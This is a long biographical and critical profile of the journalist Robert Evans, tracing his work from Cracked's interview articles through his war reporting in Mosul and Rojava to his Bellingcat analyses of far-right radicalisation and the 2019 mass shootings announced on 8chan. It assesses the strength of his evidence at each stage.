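# Robert Evans: from Cracked editor to founder of Cool Zone Media

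## What did Robert Evans do at Cracked?

Robert Evans (born 22 March 1988) is an American journalist, author and podcast host who worked from 2009 to 2017 at Cracked.com, a comedy website known for numbered-list articles. From 2018 to 2021 he wrote for Bellingcat, a group that investigates using publicly available material such as posts, chat logs and satellite images. In 2018 he started Behind the Bastards, a podcast about harmful people in history, and since 2021 he has been head of content at Cool Zone Media, a podcast network launched by iHeartMedia.

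Evans grew up in Idabel, Oklahoma, and Plano, Texas, and at first shared the conservative views of the people around him. He told Mary Steffenhagen how he moved away from those views for her profile of him, *Buy Boltcutters!* (Strange Matters, 2022). As a teenager he was a regular on the forums of Something Awful, a comedy site founded in 1999. Its moderators kept the most toxic members in check, and in 2003 a teenager who resented the moderation set up 4chan, a message board where far-right ideas later spread widely. Evans remembers the forums of his youth as strange but not evil, and he says he writes about such places partly because he knows how they work. He does not think he came close to neo-Nazism, but he feels he "narrowly avoided becoming a Republican."

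Evans became a libertarian, at first because he liked guns and drugs and disliked laws against them. During a few semesters of college, his favourite professor, a man from Aleppo, Syria, led him to question his beliefs about Muslims. At 19 he read *King Leopold's Ghost*, a popular history of Belgian atrocities in the Congo, and was furious that nobody had taught him about them. Steffenhagen treats that book as the start of Evans's move to the left, which ended in anarchism. This sequence of events comes from Evans's own recollections in interviews more than ten years later.

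Cracked began in 1958 as a humour magazine. Demand Media bought it in 2007 and concentrated on the website, according to *Scripps acquires leading digital-media humor brand Cracked to expand millennial reach* (Micheli, 2016), the press release for the site's next sale. By 2012 the site drew over 300 million page views a month, more than The Onion or CollegeHumor, according to the internet-culture reference site Know Your Meme. Its revenue in 2015 was about $11 million, and half of its audience came directly to the site rather than through a search engine or social network.

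Evans was editorial manager and led the team that produced Cracked's personal-experience articles. Writers based these on interviews with people about their unusual lives or jobs, and added jokes. According to his guest biography on the podcast network Earwolf's website, his articles averaged 64 million views a year. This is a publicity figure that appears in the same sentence in the author's note to his 2016 book, and neither source explains how the views were counted.

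### Making a personal-experience article

Evans gave the fullest account of the method in a July 2014 interview with Eve Tushnet for The American Spectator's *From Boob Jokes to Ukraine*. An article started with a reader's tip or with the team looking for someone who had lived through a particular experience. A long interview by email or Skype followed.

The team then checked who the person was. Evans said Cracked could confirm that a soldier had been in Iraq when he claimed to be, but not that a firefight had happened exactly as he described it. To judge whether such accounts were plausible, the writers compared them with whatever else they could read on the subject. They added statistics where these existed, and turned down people whose stories differed greatly from everything else and who offered no corroboration. Evans also received many pitches from disgruntled employees of companies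 such as Comcast, and he relied on colleagues with varied political and religious views to spot sources with an agenda.

Next the writers added jokes to make the piece sound like Cracked. Some articles quoted several people, as a newspaper feature would. Others told one person's story under that person's name or a pseudonym, and for these Evans promised the source during the interview that nothing would appear without their consent.

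Evans's Cracked article on the Ukrainian uprising of 2013–14, *6 Insanely Post-Apocalyptic Realities of the Ukraine Revolt*, took about 10 interviewees and 20 hours on Skype. In it, he thanks a translator, a photographer and a man who helped him organise the work. He conducted some of the interviews while protesters still held Independence Square in Kyiv. When he asked one activist what he would do if the police came for him, the man put on a bulletproof vest and showed a revolver to the webcam.

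The finished piece has six headings, each a practical lesson about overthrowing a government, under which the protesters explain logistics. They packed snow into rubbish bags to make bricks for a wall and divided the square into camps. Some camps cooked, some guarded the perimeter and one ran Wi-Fi and shared laptops. A woman whom Evans calls "Olesya" describes the Automaidan, a volunteer fleet of cars that carried supplies and swarmed police traffic stops. Police seized a radio from one car, called the other drivers to a meeting point and ambushed them. Her husband was among those they beat and arrested. Evans put his jokes in the narration and photo captions and kept them out of the testimony, so a reader can always tell the two apart.

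The interviews produced detail that a short news report would have no room for, but they came almost entirely from one side. Ten sources were enough to confirm how the barricades worked, though they were all likely to agree about the government. Evans quotes no riot policeman and no supporter of President Viktor Yanukovych, and he himself calls the $15 billion Russia offered Yanukovych a bribe.

Single-person narratives carried a different risk. Because they were told in the source's own voice, a writer adding jokes could easily give a trafficking victim or a nurse one she would never have made. Approval protected people from that and also protected their anonymity, which Evans said was the most common worry. For an article about life in a part of Mexico under cartel control, the team spent as long disguising the source as writing the piece.

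Newspapers generally refuse to give sources this kind of veto, because a source could use it to remove anything unflattering without readers knowing. Cracked did pull articles when the subject was unhappy with them. Evans presented the arrangement as a matter of decency, saying, "We're not out to 'gotcha.'" The policy is reasonable when the source is a survivor of abuse, but harder to defend when the source had power over others.

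Tushnet, who admired the series, criticized an article about what the public does not know about prison. Its source was a former prison guard, Cedric Coleman. She did not doubt that his experiences were real, but she objected that he presented guards as the powerless party. She also objected that the article described prison rape as rarer than films suggest without mentioning that staff commit most of the reported sexual abuse. Evans conceded that his source might be biased and that one man's experience could not cover the subject. He said that if he returned to it, he would want "a couple of guards and a couple of inmates".

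None of Cracked's checks would have caught this problem, because Coleman had been a guard and what he described was plausible. He left out information that only a second source with different interests was likely to supply. Evans's remedy amounts to giving up single-person narratives on contested subjects, along with the promise of approval. Tushnet judged most of the other pieces she had read honest and fair, but as a reader she could not re-report them.

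### Reading ISIS's magazine

In November 2015 Evans used the list format for an article based on documents. He read every issue of *Dabiq*, a glossy English-language magazine published by ISIS, the Islamic State, an armed group that had held large parts of Iraq and Syria since 2014. His premise was that politicians and pundits filtered most of what Americans heard about ISIS, while the group was willing to explain what it wanted.

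The forum user norseamd, in *7 Things I Learned Reading Every Issue Of ISIS's Magazine*, a discussion thread named after the article, copied out the introduction and all seven headings. In the order Evans gave them, his findings were:

- The magazine is a slick, professional product.
- ISIS is very honest in it about some things.
- The group is extremely skilled with the media.
- It wants violent reprisals.
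- Certain things frighten it.
- It regards the United States as a reliable source of weapons.
- Outsiders do not really understand how ISIS sees the world.

The claim about reprisals mattered most for policy. If ISIS hoped to be attacked, a Western invasion would serve its purposes. A member of the military network RallyPoint shared the article in *Know your enemy* (23 November 2015), saying that it went against mainstream thinking about ISIS and implied other ways of fighting the group. One of norseamd's readers objected that ISIS wanted only weak reprisals and would not welcome an overwhelming one. A more basic difficulty is that propaganda is evidence of what a group wants its readers to believe, and a boast about welcoming invasion may be bravado.

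Evans told Strange Matters that this article was "the first time I got taken seriously as a journalist". He put that down to doing the unpleasant work of reading a thousand pages of propaganda in a weekend, when "nobody else was willing to do that". Both the page count and the claim that nobody else would do it are somewhat inflated. The article itself gives the total as 700-plus pages, which fits the magazine better. The terrorism researcher J.M. Berger, interviewed for WNYC Studios' *Dabiq Magazine*, counted twelve issues at around that time. A thousand pages would mean an average of 83 per issue, but the first two had 50 and 44, according to Gambhir (2014), a study for the Institute for the Study of War.

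Gambhir's paper also shows that specialists were reading *Dabiq* closely in August 2014, more than a year before Evans. She concluded that ISIS was using it to recruit immigrants for its new state. The Carter Center, the human-rights organisation that Jimmy Carter founded, analysed the imagery of the first ten issues in its *Overview of Daesh's Online Recruitment Propaganda Magazine, Dabiq*. Evans added a version that people outside the field would finish. One reader in norseamd's thread had thought of looking at the magazine himself but could not stomach it; another called the article perhaps the best reporting on ISIS he had read. The military news site SOFREP republished the article's opening as *7 Things I Learned Reading Every Issue Of ISIS's Magazine*. Evans kept writing about the war against ISIS for Cracked, and later reported for the site from Mosul.

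### *A Brief History of Vice*

Evans published his first book, *A Brief History of Vice* (Evans, 2016), on 9 August 2016. In it, he argues that drink, drugs, sex and bad behaviour in general helped to build civilisation. Its fifteen chapters range from alcohol among early primates to modern designer drugs, including sex work in the ancient world and coffee in early Islam. Evans interviewed scholars, read research, and tried things out on himself and his friends.

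Publishers Weekly's *A (Brief) History of Vice* (2016) describes several of Evans's trials. He staged a musical performance at a replica of Stonehenge to test whether the monument could have been a dance venue, and the acoustics were excellent. He drank a mixture of his own urine, garlic and wild tobacco, supposedly a Mayan cure for constipation, and it worked. A snack of coffee and clarified butter sustained him through a marathon. For a Cracked video, he and his colleagues drank his reconstruction of soma, an intoxicant praised in the Hindu Vedas.

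These trials can show that a recipe has some effect, but not that ancient people used it in that form or that it changed their societies. Doses are especially hard to reproduce because there is no original plant to compare. Evans had a similar problem when he once served his housemates a cannabis milkshake from an Indian recipe. He had first tried it with weaker Indian cannabis and did not adjust for the stronger cannabis in Los Angeles. David Bell, a housemate who worked under him at Cracked, told Steffenhagen that they were "high for days".

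In the opening chapter of *A Brief History of Vice*, which Barnes & Noble's page for the book reproduces at length, Evans presents the "drunken monkey hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, ripe fruit ferments, so the smell of alcohol led primates to sugar. Those that liked alcohol ate more, survived better and passed the taste on. He supports this with ADH4, an enzyme that breaks down alcohol during digestion, and with the pen-tailed tree shrew of Malaysia, which drinks fermented palm nectar every night without seeming drunk. He treats the shrew as a stand-in for the ancestors of primates.

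*Dietary ethanol ingestion by free-ranging spider monkeys (Ateles geoffroyi)* supports what Evans writes about tree shrews. It reports that both they and slow lorises regularly drink the nectar, sometimes at rates that would intoxicate a human. But Evans is wrong about the enzyme. He writes that the ability to metabolise alcohol arose in some of the first primates, and that ADH4 lets monkeys digest alcohol as it does humans. Carrigan and colleagues had tested the enzyme from 18 primate species and reconstructed nine ancestral versions. They found it almost inactive towards alcohol in most primates, as *Alcohol discrimination and preferences in two species of nectar-feeding primate* recounts. A single mutation made it 40 times more effective, and that mutation arose in the common ancestor of humans and the African apes, and separately in the aye-aye, a lemur. *The Promise of an Evolutionary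 Perspective of Alcohol Consumption* dates the change in the apes to about 10 million years ago, when they were starting to forage on the ground, where overripe fruit collects. Evans gives the same date, but the first primates lived tens of millions of years earlier, so the enzyme is evidence about apes and only weak evidence about the origin of primates.

He also presents a serious hypothesis as settled, claiming "hard scientific evidence" that only the monkeys that drank passed on their genes. No such evidence exists. The primatologist Katharine Milton surveyed field researchers and argued that primates rarely eat overripe fruit, an objection that *Tools to tipple* reports alongside its own observations of chimpanzees drinking alcohol. Opinion has since moved somewhat in Evans's direction. Dominy, Fannin and colleagues (2025), in *Fermented fruits*, see mounting evidence that fermented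 fruit matters in the diet of African apes. Still, *Ethanol ingestion via frugivory in wild chimpanzees* describes its work as a way to begin testing the hypothesis, and the abstract of Duke University's January 2026 talk, *The Drunken Monkey*, says only that modern drinking "may" reflect this ancestry.

Reviewers disagreed about how much this mattered. Publishers Weekly wrote that a surprising number of his theories held up. Manhattan Book Review's *A Brief History of Vice* found that he did not answer his questions in a scholarly way, and The Manual's *Our Favorite Vices From A New Book on Bad Behavior* called the result more a log of his feats of endurance. David Wong's praise in the publisher's publicity carries less weight because Wong was the pen name of Jason Pargin, Cracked's executive editor.

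### The end of his time at Cracked

E.W. Scripps, an American broadcasting company, bought Cracked for $39 million in April 2016, hoping to expand in video. In August 2017 the site launched Cracked Gets Personal, a podcast in which Evans and Brandon Johnson revisited ten of their favourite interview subjects. They made the podcast, which took a year to record, because the written articles lost the subjects' voices.

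By then the business was failing. Cracked had about two million YouTube subscribers but wasn't bringing in the revenue Scripps expected, and in the autumn Scripps wrote off nearly $36 million of the purchase price. In early December it laid off 25 people, most of the staff, according to Splinter's *Cracked Lays Off 25 As the Great Digital Media Purge Continues*. Pargin told readers that a core group of editors remained.

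No account of Evans's career establishes whether he was one of the 25 people dismissed. Splinter did not list them. Know Your Meme names five people who announced on 4 December that they had lost their jobs, including Katy Stoll and Cody Johnston, who later hosted a podcast with Evans, but not Evans himself. His employment at Cracked ended in 2017, which is consistent with either a dismissal or a resignation. In 2018 he was working with iHeartMedia on Behind the Bastards.

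## What did he report from Iraq, Ukraine and Syria?

Evans began travelling to war zones while he still worked at Cracked. His best-documented trips are to Mosul in northern Iraq in 2017 and to north-east Syria in 2019. Short biographies, such as the one from the Centre for Investigative Journalism, a British training charity, call him a conflict journalist in Iraq and Ukraine but give no dates.

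After the *Dabiq* article, Evans spent several years travelling to Iraqi Kurdistan to cover the war against ISIS and the civil war across the border in Syria, according to Strange Matters. Steffenhagen writes that he visited northern Syria "again" in 2019, but she describes no earlier visit. Evans has also said he talked to Syrians on the refugee route between Serbia and Hungary and went to eight or nine refugee camps in two countries to meet victims of ISIS.

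His work in Ukraine is much harder to trace. On his fundraising page for *The War on Everyone*, his 2019 audiobook about the American far right, Evans said he had covered wars in Ukraine and Iraq, and linked to a 360-degree documentary he had filmed in Mosul. He had reported his Cracked article about the Kyiv uprising over Skype. In "An Update on Ukraine", a 2022 episode of his daily podcast, *It Could Happen Here*, he discussed the Russian invasion from a studio with the researcher Aram Shabanian, and the combat he recalled from his own experience was in Mosul. He may well have reported from Ukraine in person, but no article or recording from such a visit is easy to find.

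### A school under ISIS

ISIS captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014. In the Cracked article *Think Your School Is Rough?*, Evans described what then happened in the city's schools, based on a three-day visit. The article is undated, but he probably visited in about March or April 2017. Teachers in east Mosul, which the army had retaken that January, had been free of ISIS for a couple of months, and ISIS still held most of the west, which Iraqi forces finished retaking in July.

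Evans first met a teacher he calls Mr. Mohammed at a refugee camp outside west Mosul. Two days later he visited a school in east Mosul and talked to about half a dozen teachers. Ms. Faeruz, who had taught for 32 years, did most of the talking. He also interviewed two fathers and Abdulrahman, an 11-year-old boy nicknamed Abood who had spent almost two semesters in an ISIS-run school.

Mr. Mohammed estimated that 5 percent of pupils kept attending under ISIS. He had fled after a month and relied on friends and colleagues who stayed. Evans checked the figure against the school in the east, where teachers said 50 to 60 pupils had attended under ISIS and 700 did now. That is 7 to 9 percent, close to Mr. Mohammed's estimate. But the 700 may have included children from other parts of the city, and it is unclear which part of the occupation either figure covers. The two figures make it likely that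 attendance collapsed, but they are too little evidence to estimate a rate for a city of 1.5 million people.

The witnesses differed on how dangerous it was to keep children out of school. A father called Abu Ahmed said ISIS had threatened to come for the fathers of absent children, but he withdrew his child after one semester and nothing happened. Mr. Mohammed knew of a man whom ISIS killed after his son admitted to the religious police why he was not in class. Evans explains the difference by the size of the ISIS force in Mosul. It had between 4,500 and 7,500 fighters, too few to search 200,000 households, so it could punish some families severely but could not enforce attendance.

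ISIS separated boys from girls and male teachers from female ones, burned the textbooks and shot holes in the school's water tank. The new lessons were largely about war. Ms. Faeruz described one problem in which pupils had to place five or six bombs inside a circle, and Abood's class had to copy a drawing of a bomb for homework. Evans asked Abood whom the fighters taught him to kill, half expecting him to say Americans. Abood, whose father was a former policeman, said the police and the Iraqi army.

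Evans took the most care with a widely shared online story that ISIS schools made children behead dolls. Ms. Faeruz said this had not happened at her school or any other that she knew of in Mosul, and she called the whole story a lie. Evans accepted her account of those schools but wrote that the practice happened mainly in special training camps for children who had joined the group. Her denial is good evidence about ordinary schools, where she worked, but not about camps she would have had no reason to enter.

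Photographs of ISIS textbooks had appeared in many Western outlets. Evans also explained that local "fixers", who arrange interviews and translate for foreign reporters, sold complete printed copies for hundreds of dollars. Abood said that ISIS gave head teachers the books on CD and told parents to pay 75,000 dinars for printing, but most pupils left before their families had printed anything. Few children in Mosul may ever have held a copy, yet Evans still built much of the article around pictures of the books, including one his own fixer had sent.

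Evans declared Mr. Mohammed wrong for saying that ISIS had dropped geography, but his evidence was a textbook on geology, a different subject. He handled a small dispute about taekwondo better. Abood said ISIS had forbidden it, while a former prisoner said he had seen the group's child recruits practising it. Evans printed both statements and added that he was not fully convinced the former prisoner could recognise taekwondo.

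The article's main conclusion is that ISIS was bad at indoctrinating children. Abood hated the lessons, and said the fighters he met got information out of children mostly with toys and fear. But Evans interviewed families who had stayed or fled when ISIS retreated. According to Ms. Faeruz, most of the pupils who remained after the first semester or two were the children of ISIS fighters, and they went west with their parents. Evans therefore could not interview the children on whom the teaching was most likely to have worked.

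Evans learned of one such boy, Haris, through Abood. Haris was about 13, spied for ISIS and carried a pistol it had given him. Abood thought Haris had joined because an airstrike destroyed his house, and had heard that special forces later killed him. Evans used the story to argue that bombing the city and then failing to rebuild it might do more damage than ISIS had. The argument is plausible, but its main example relies on what one child believed about another child's motives.

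The teachers' accounts of their own situation are much firmer evidence, because they were describing their present lives. None had received a salary for two and a half years. The Iraqi government had stopped paying its employees in Mosul while ISIS held the city and was only beginning to resume. The teachers had cleaned the school themselves, had no running water, and were buying books and clothes for pupils with their own money. They complained, sometimes almost shouting, that the United States had sent no help. Every schoolchild Evans saw had a new backpack from UNICEF, the UN children's agency. He asked readers to donate to UNICEF, then asked his editors for a closing joke, which they refused.

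A note under the article asked for Indiegogo donations to a separate project, a documentary that Evans and a videographer named Magenta were filming about young Iraqis who reported on ISIS. It is unclear whether they finished it. Evans discussed a similar subject in the season finale of the podcast Cracked Gets Personal. Cracked's *Behind Every War News Story Is A 20-Something College Kid* advertises the episode as about fixers, students who worked for foreign reporters to pay their way through college. The 360-degree Mosul film may also have come from the documentary project, but nothing establishes a connection.

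### What Mosul changed

Evans also spent time at the front. Five years later, on It Could Happen Here, he described being with an Iraqi mortar team while an ISIS sniper shot at them. The team fired nine or ten rounds, each closer than the last, until they killed the sniper, and Evans cheered with everyone else. On the way out, his fixer, Sangar, who had grown up in Mosul, asked how many rounds it had taken, and then wondered what else they had hit.

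The next day Evans met people fleeing the city, some of whom had lost relatives to Iraqi or coalition strikes. He also came upon a dead ISIS fighter in a position where he believed the man's wife had spent days treating his wounds. Evans considered whether she was a captive but decided from her first aid that she cared for him, though the first aid doesn't prove it. He told the story to explain why he dislikes it when people far from a war celebrate videos of soldiers dying, though he still thought the fighter had to be killed. He added that there is no credible count of the civilians who died in Mosul and probably never will be.

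He told Strange Matters that "the entire guiding motive-force of my career and life" took shape during those days. His parents had supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and for a long time he had too. He talked to his parents after walking through a shattered neighbourhood that smelled of the bodies under the rubble, and concluded that they did not care about the consequences of how they had voted. He came to believe that somebody can be "nice" and still be an accomplice to evil. He found it very difficult to continue the relationship, though he was in contact with them again by the time his mother was dying in 2021.

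In the summer of 2020, Evans said on the podcast Worst Year Ever that the federal officers in Portland, Oregon, were the same kind of men who had burned Mosul to the ground to drive ISIS out, and that since Mosul his overriding aim had been to stop this from happening to other cities. His experience in Mosul explains his urgency better than it supports the comparison. Iraqi and Kurdish troops and an international coalition fought for months there against thousands of entrenched fighters, whereas the officers in Portland were using tear gas and impact munitions on protesters. These may both have been abuses of force, but that doesn't make Portland an early stage of what happened in Mosul. Evans had already used the idea in It Could Happen Here, his 2019 series about a possible American civil war, which drew on the conflicts he had covered.

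### Rojava and *The Women's War*

In mid-2019 Evans went to Rojava, the largely Kurdish-led autonomous region that emerged in north-east Syria during the civil war. His listeners had given more than $40,000 through GoFundMe for his international reporting. He travelled with Jake Hanrahan, a British journalist who runs the conflict-reporting outlet Popular Front, and turned the trip into a podcast series, *The Women's War* (2020).

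After seeing the destruction in Mosul, Evans looked at what people in Rojava might build after war. Between two and four million people lived there under a system based on the ideas of Murray Bookchin, an American libertarian socialist, and Abdullah Öcalan, a Kurdish militant leader imprisoned in Turkey. Residents were supposed to make decisions in neighbourhood assemblies called communes and in councils covering larger areas. Cooperatives ran part of the economy. The region's constitution guaranteed equality for women and rights to housing, healthcare, employment and self-defence, and made environmental sustainability a principle of government. Rojava was best known abroad for its all-women military units, which had fought ISIS.

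One episode takes place in al-Hol, a huge camp where the Kurdish-led forces held relatives of ISIS fighters. Evans, Hanrahan and their interpreter, Khabat Abbas, interviewed two women from the Caribbean, Alia and Abbi, who had left fairly ordinary lives to join ISIS. One said that both sides had killed people and that she did not think ISIS was especially extreme, though Evans says in his narration that an extremist may not be the best judge of that.

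The reporters then asked about the Yazidis, a religious minority whom ISIS murdered and enslaved. Alia said she knew two Yazidi women who had been slaves of a Bosnian man, and that one had told her she loved her master. Hanrahan told Alia that she, a Black woman, had just justified slavery to him. Alia backed off, saying she did not know the woman's history, but then argued that people had always driven others from their homes. Evans asked whether she thought that cycle could be broken.

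Detainees who hope to go home have good reason to sound repentant, so the women's defence of ISIS was probably sincere. Alia's story about the Yazidi woman is very weak evidence, since a slave could hardly speak freely to a member of the group that had enslaved her. Two interviews also can't show what other women in the camp believed. For *Life inside Syria's al-Hol camp* (2020), Mironova conducted around 20 in-depth interviews there in English, Russian and Serbo-Croatian. She stayed in touch with several of the women for nearly a year, which let her see whether their accounts changed. Evans could not do that in a single meeting.

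Evans came away from Rojava with what he called an "intoxicating sense of potential". Seeing people act directly to improve life for themselves and their neighbours strengthened his belief in radical democracy without strong leaders. The series also deals with the hostile powers on Rojava's borders and the difficulty of deciding how such a society should treat unrepentant extremists.

Human-rights investigators paid more attention to people who had not chosen the project. Amnesty International reported in 2015 that the Kurdish-led authorities had demolished homes and forced residents out of villages taken from ISIS, which it considered a war crime. In 2017 a UN commission of inquiry found no evidence of a campaign against Arabs because of their ethnicity. In 2024 Amnesty described torture and deaths in the region's detention system, where the authorities held people for years without charge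 or trial.

Al-Hol was part of that system. A March 2024 article on the camp, reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes (2024), describes decapitated bodies in a cesspit and a child with a bullet hole in his temple. It argues that "concentration camp" would be a more accurate name, because tens of thousands of people, many of them children, were in effect serving life sentences there. The communes and councils Evans admired could work well for their members while the same administration treated detainees this way. His account is therefore more useful for understanding what Rojava's supporters were trying to build than for judging how the administration governed.

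A few months after Evans's visit, President Donald Trump pulled US troops out of the area, and Turkey attacked. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the following March the Kurdish-led forces agreed to merge into the new Syrian state. By March 2026 the Syrian authorities were closing the camps those forces had run, according to *The women of IS* (2026), from the BBC podcast The Global Jigsaw.

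## How did he become a source on online extremism?

In 2018 Evans began writing about the American far right for Bellingcat, founded by Eliot Higgins. He worked much as he had when studying ISIS's magazine, reading large amounts of what extremists wrote for one another and explaining it to people who hadn't read it. Before he stopped in 2021, he covered leaked chat logs, the message board where three mass shooters announced their attacks, and a movement preparing for civil war. He also spent the summer of 2020 filming protests in Portland, Oregon, where he had settled early in Trump's first term.

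### Seventy-five conversion stories

In October 2018, Bellingcat published Evans's study *From Memes to Infowars*, which collected 75 fascist activists' accounts of how they came to their beliefs. The activists call this "red-pilling", after a pill in the 1999 film *The Matrix* that shows the hero what the world is really like. The accounts came from conversations that the media collective Unicorn Riot had obtained from Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, and published.

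This archive held more than 760,000 posts in August 2018, when it supplied the evidence for Bellingcat's *Fascist Activists Have Spent The Last Year Trying to Win Over Police* (2018). Members of the groups advised one another to hide their "power level", meaning how extreme they were, so their private chats could reveal beliefs they denied in public. But people also boast in private chats, and Bellingcat conceded that the talk of converting white police officers might be only boasting.

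Raw Story's *American fascists explain how 'ironic racism' acted as a gateway* (2018) reports that 39 of the 75 activists credited the internet with their conversion. The main online sources were 4chan, the conspiracy-theory outlet Infowars and far-right YouTubers. Many activists also mentioned Donald Trump's election. Activists commonly started with racist or antisemitic jokes that they did not mean, or thought they did not mean, and ended with sincere belief.

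The figure of 39 is weak evidence of how people in general become fascists. Evans took his sample from people who already spent time in online chat rooms, which probably inflates the internet's share. He relied only on their own accounts of what had changed their minds, and he had no comparison group of people who saw the same material and were not persuaded. He acknowledged the last problem, pointing out that millions of people had seen ironic racism and 4chan's politics board without becoming fascists.

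Other researchers got broadly similar results from similar material. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights group that tracks extremists, published *McInnes, Molyneux, and 4chan* in April 2018. It tallied the influences that posters named, and the most common were 4chan's politics board and Jared Taylor, a veteran white nationalist. A later British study covered 40 activists from the group Patriotic Alternative. According to City St George's, the London university where the study's author works, 33 of them said social media was important to their conversion and 27 cited YouTube.

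All three counts rely on what converts say about themselves. In the British study, *Red pill stories*, Karas treats these accounts partly as stories of approaching racial apocalypse, which converts have reasons to tell whether or not they remember accurately. Marwick and Furl (2025) object to the word "redpilling" because it suggests that extremist material can change a mind instantly. They found that people were socialised slowly through repeated exposure, which is close to Evans's own description of radicalisation as a process with several causes.

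### The Christchurch manifesto

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He announced the attack on 8chan, posted links to a manifesto and streamed the killing on Facebook. The programmer Fredrick Brennan set up 8chan, an anonymous message board, because he was frustrated with 4chan, according to the BBC's *What is 8chan?*. The site's sections ranged from anime to left-wing politics, but neo-Nazis gathered on its politics board, /pol/.

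Evans analysed the Christchurch gunman's manifesto within hours, in Bellingcat's *Shitposting, Inspirational Terrorism, and the Christchurch Mosque Massacre* (2019). He argued that the gunman had laid a trap for journalists looking for his motives. Much of the text was "shitposting", which Evans defined as posting huge amounts of mostly ironic, low-quality material to provoke people who know less about the internet and derail any useful discussion.

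His main example was a passage crediting the American commentator Candace Owens with starting the gunman's radicalisation. People online quickly picked up on it, and Owens responded. Evans looked at the manifesto's next passage, a joke that a children's video game had taught the author ethno-nationalism. He concluded that the gunman had probably included Owens to set the American left and right against each other, though he thought the man probably did watch her videos.

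Evans looked for the sincere parts by finding ideas that the gunman repeated and that fitted the other evidence. The gunman wrote several times in the manifesto that he hoped the massacre would lead to gun control in the United States, and that this would cause a civil war. He had painted the number 14 in several places on his weapons, referring to a slogan by David Lane. Lane had belonged to a neo-Nazi terrorist group named after one in a novel about such a war. The gunman also said he admired Oswald Mosley, the British fascist leader of the 1930s, who was too obscure to be useful as bait.

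This is a sensible way to read a document by a hostile author, but it can only show what is probably true. A claim can be true even if it appears next to a joke, and propagandists repeat lies as well as things they believe. Evans mostly hedged accordingly. He also summarised most of the propaganda instead of reprinting it, although he printed Lane's slogan in full.

Evans was less careful about the reaction on 8chan. Without giving a count, he described page after page of celebration and very few negative remarks, most of them from users afraid that the authorities would close the board. GNET (2021), a research network on extremism and technology, reported an analysis of 4chan posts in which 48 percent supported the attacker, 14 percent opposed him, 28 percent were miscellaneous and 10 percent called the attack a false flag, meaning that someone else had staged it. These figures don't contradict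 Evans, because 4chan was a different site with a larger audience, but they show that a few screenshots can leave out much of the reaction.

New Statesman (2019) cited the analysis on the day of the attack, and NPR interviewed Evans about it the next day (WFAE, 2019). Higgins told Strange Matters that the article "seemed to do a lot to stop the mainstream media falling for that trap."

Higgins ran the organisation that published the article, and he offered no comparison with earlier coverage. Some independent evidence suggests that reporters behaved better than usual. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Terrorism bred online requires anticipatory, not reactionary coverage* (2019), the researcher Joan Donovan noted fewer links to far-right sites and no rush to interview white supremacists. But Whitney Phillips, a communications scholar at Syracuse University, had also warned on Twitter that the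 manifesto was a trap, and guidelines on covering mass shootings had existed for years, so nobody can say how much Evans contributed, though he probably helped.

### Poway and El Paso

After the Christchurch shootings, Evans read /pol/ almost every day. On 27 April 2019, another gunman who had announced his attack there killed one worshipper and wounded three other people at a synagogue in Poway, California. Evans responded with a Bellingcat article, *Ignore The Poway Synagogue Shooter's Manifesto* (2019), which focused on the manifesto's intended readers rather than the text itself.

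The first reply to the gunman's announcement had urged him to "get the high score", meaning to kill as many people as possible. A month earlier, Evans had found users translating the Christchurch manifesto in the hope of inspiring attacks in other countries. The Poway gunman wrote that he had been reading the board for a year and a half and had decided to act about two weeks after Christchurch. When asked what an outsider should believe amid so many in-jokes, Evans said to "take the Nazi stuff seriously."

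Evans wrote that 8chan's /pol/ board had radicalised both the Poway and Christchurch gunmen. The evidence is good for the Poway gunman, who repeatedly credited 8chan with radicalising him, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *With Poway synagogue shooting, online hate comes alive again* (2019). It is weaker for the Christchurch gunman, whose announcement and in-jokes show that he wanted an audience on 8chan, but who could have acquired his beliefs elsewhere.

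By then the board's users knew who Evans was. After he discussed the site in a documentary for the Australian broadcaster ABC, one of them put a bounty of 15 bitcoin on his head and posted a doctored picture of him with a bullet hole in it. Evans valued the bounty at roughly $60,000 and Strange Matters at $75,000, probably because they used exchange rates from different days. Evans thought the threat might be a joke, but wrote that jokes on /pol/ tended to turn into violence. When he mentioned the bounty on Twitter, other users accused him of posting it himself.

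On 3 August 2019 a third gunman who had posted on /pol/ attacked a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, killing 23 people. In Bellingcat's *The El Paso Shooting and the Gamification of Terror* (2019), Evans argued that 8chan's one real innovation in terrorism was to turn mass murder into a game. Users compared body counts like scores, and the Christchurch gunman had filmed from a helmet camera so that his attack looked like a first-person shooter.

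Evans introduced this argument with a poorly chosen example. A user had asked whether nobody would "check these incredible digits", and Evans took the digits to be the number of dead. He later added that the user might have meant repeated numerals in a post's ID, a common and often harmless joke on such boards. The argument still holds despite the mistake, because his evidence also included the "high score" reply from Poway and an image called "beatmyscore.png" that users shared for months after Christchurch.

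He also overstated his record as a forecaster. After Christchurch he had told interviewers to expect another attack every month or two, and he now wrote that the prediction had "proven accurate". Poway came six weeks after Christchurch, but El Paso came fourteen weeks after Poway. He was right that there would be more attacks and that the killers would cite one another, which was the more useful part of the warning.

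A week after the El Paso shooting, Evans finished the text of his audiobook *The War on Everyone*, which covers neo-Nazis, militias and the Christian Identity movement. He recounts how Klansmen intimidated Vietnamese fishermen on the Texas coast after a dispute over crab traps in 1979. He also describes the Order, a terrorist group that stole about $4 million in 1984 and spent much of it on early computers that connected white-nationalist groups around the country. Evans complained that when he told broadcasters the movement was older than the internet they knew, they always cut that part of the interview. This history is a necessary correction to his articles on 8chan, which can give the impression that closing one website would solve most of the problem.

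### The boogaloo movement

In January 2020 Evans noticed a new kind of activist at a gun-rights rally in Virginia. These activists talked about the "boogaloo", a coming civil war. The name came from an old joke about sequels that refers to the 1984 film *Breakin' 2: Electric Boogaloo*. The ADL, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, cites Bellingcat's suggestion that 4chan's weapons board played an important part in the term's history.

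Evans and the journalist Jason Wilson published their account of the boogaloo movement on 27 May 2020, two days after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Longform's *The Boogaloo Movement Is Not What You Think* reproduces their conclusion. They wrote that members were not uniformly racist, and that some condemned police shootings of Black people and praised Black nationalist self-defence groups. But they also wrote that members, however ironic they sounded, were "actively preparing for armed confrontation with law enforcement".

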